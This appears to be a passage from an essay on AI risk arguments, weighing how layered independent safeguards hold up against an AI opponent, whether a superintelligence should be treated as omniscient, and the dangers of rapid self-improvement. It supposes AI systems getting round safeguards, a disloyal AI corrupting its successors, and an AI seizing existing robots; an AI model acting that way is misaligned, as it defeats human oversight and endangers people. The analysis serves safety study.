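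Imperfect safeguards can work well together against a limited opponent. If a plan has to get past five independent checks that each catch it half the time, it will get past all five only about 3% of the time. The calculation fails if the checks share a weakness, for instance because the same AI designed them all, and each check may catch less as the AI improves. Both problems are reasons to test the safeguards and make them different from one another, which would be pointless against an omnipotent opponent.

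Ord warns against treating the product of an intelligence explosion as omniscient. This matters here because a safeguard could work by exploiting something the system was bad at. Abram Demski, another participant in the Buterin discussion, makes the familiar argument that a superintelligence would find a plan nobody had thought of. Anyone who gives that answer to every defence is assuming that the AI can always find a way around it, which is what they need to show.

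Finding one thing a superintelligence couldn't do doesn't justify dismissing all the risk. Ord doubts that growth could become infinite, but says this doesn't make self-improvement safe. Safety research and governments might not keep up even with a constant tenfold speed-up. Bigger jumps between models would also leave less chance to learn from the failures of moderately powerful ones, and a single disloyal AI might corrupt all its successors.

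A limit weakens an argument about danger only if it blocks a step the argument needs. Slow laboratory work is a serious problem for a plan that depends on inventing molecular factories within a week, but it does nothing to stop an AI from taking control of robots that people have already built.
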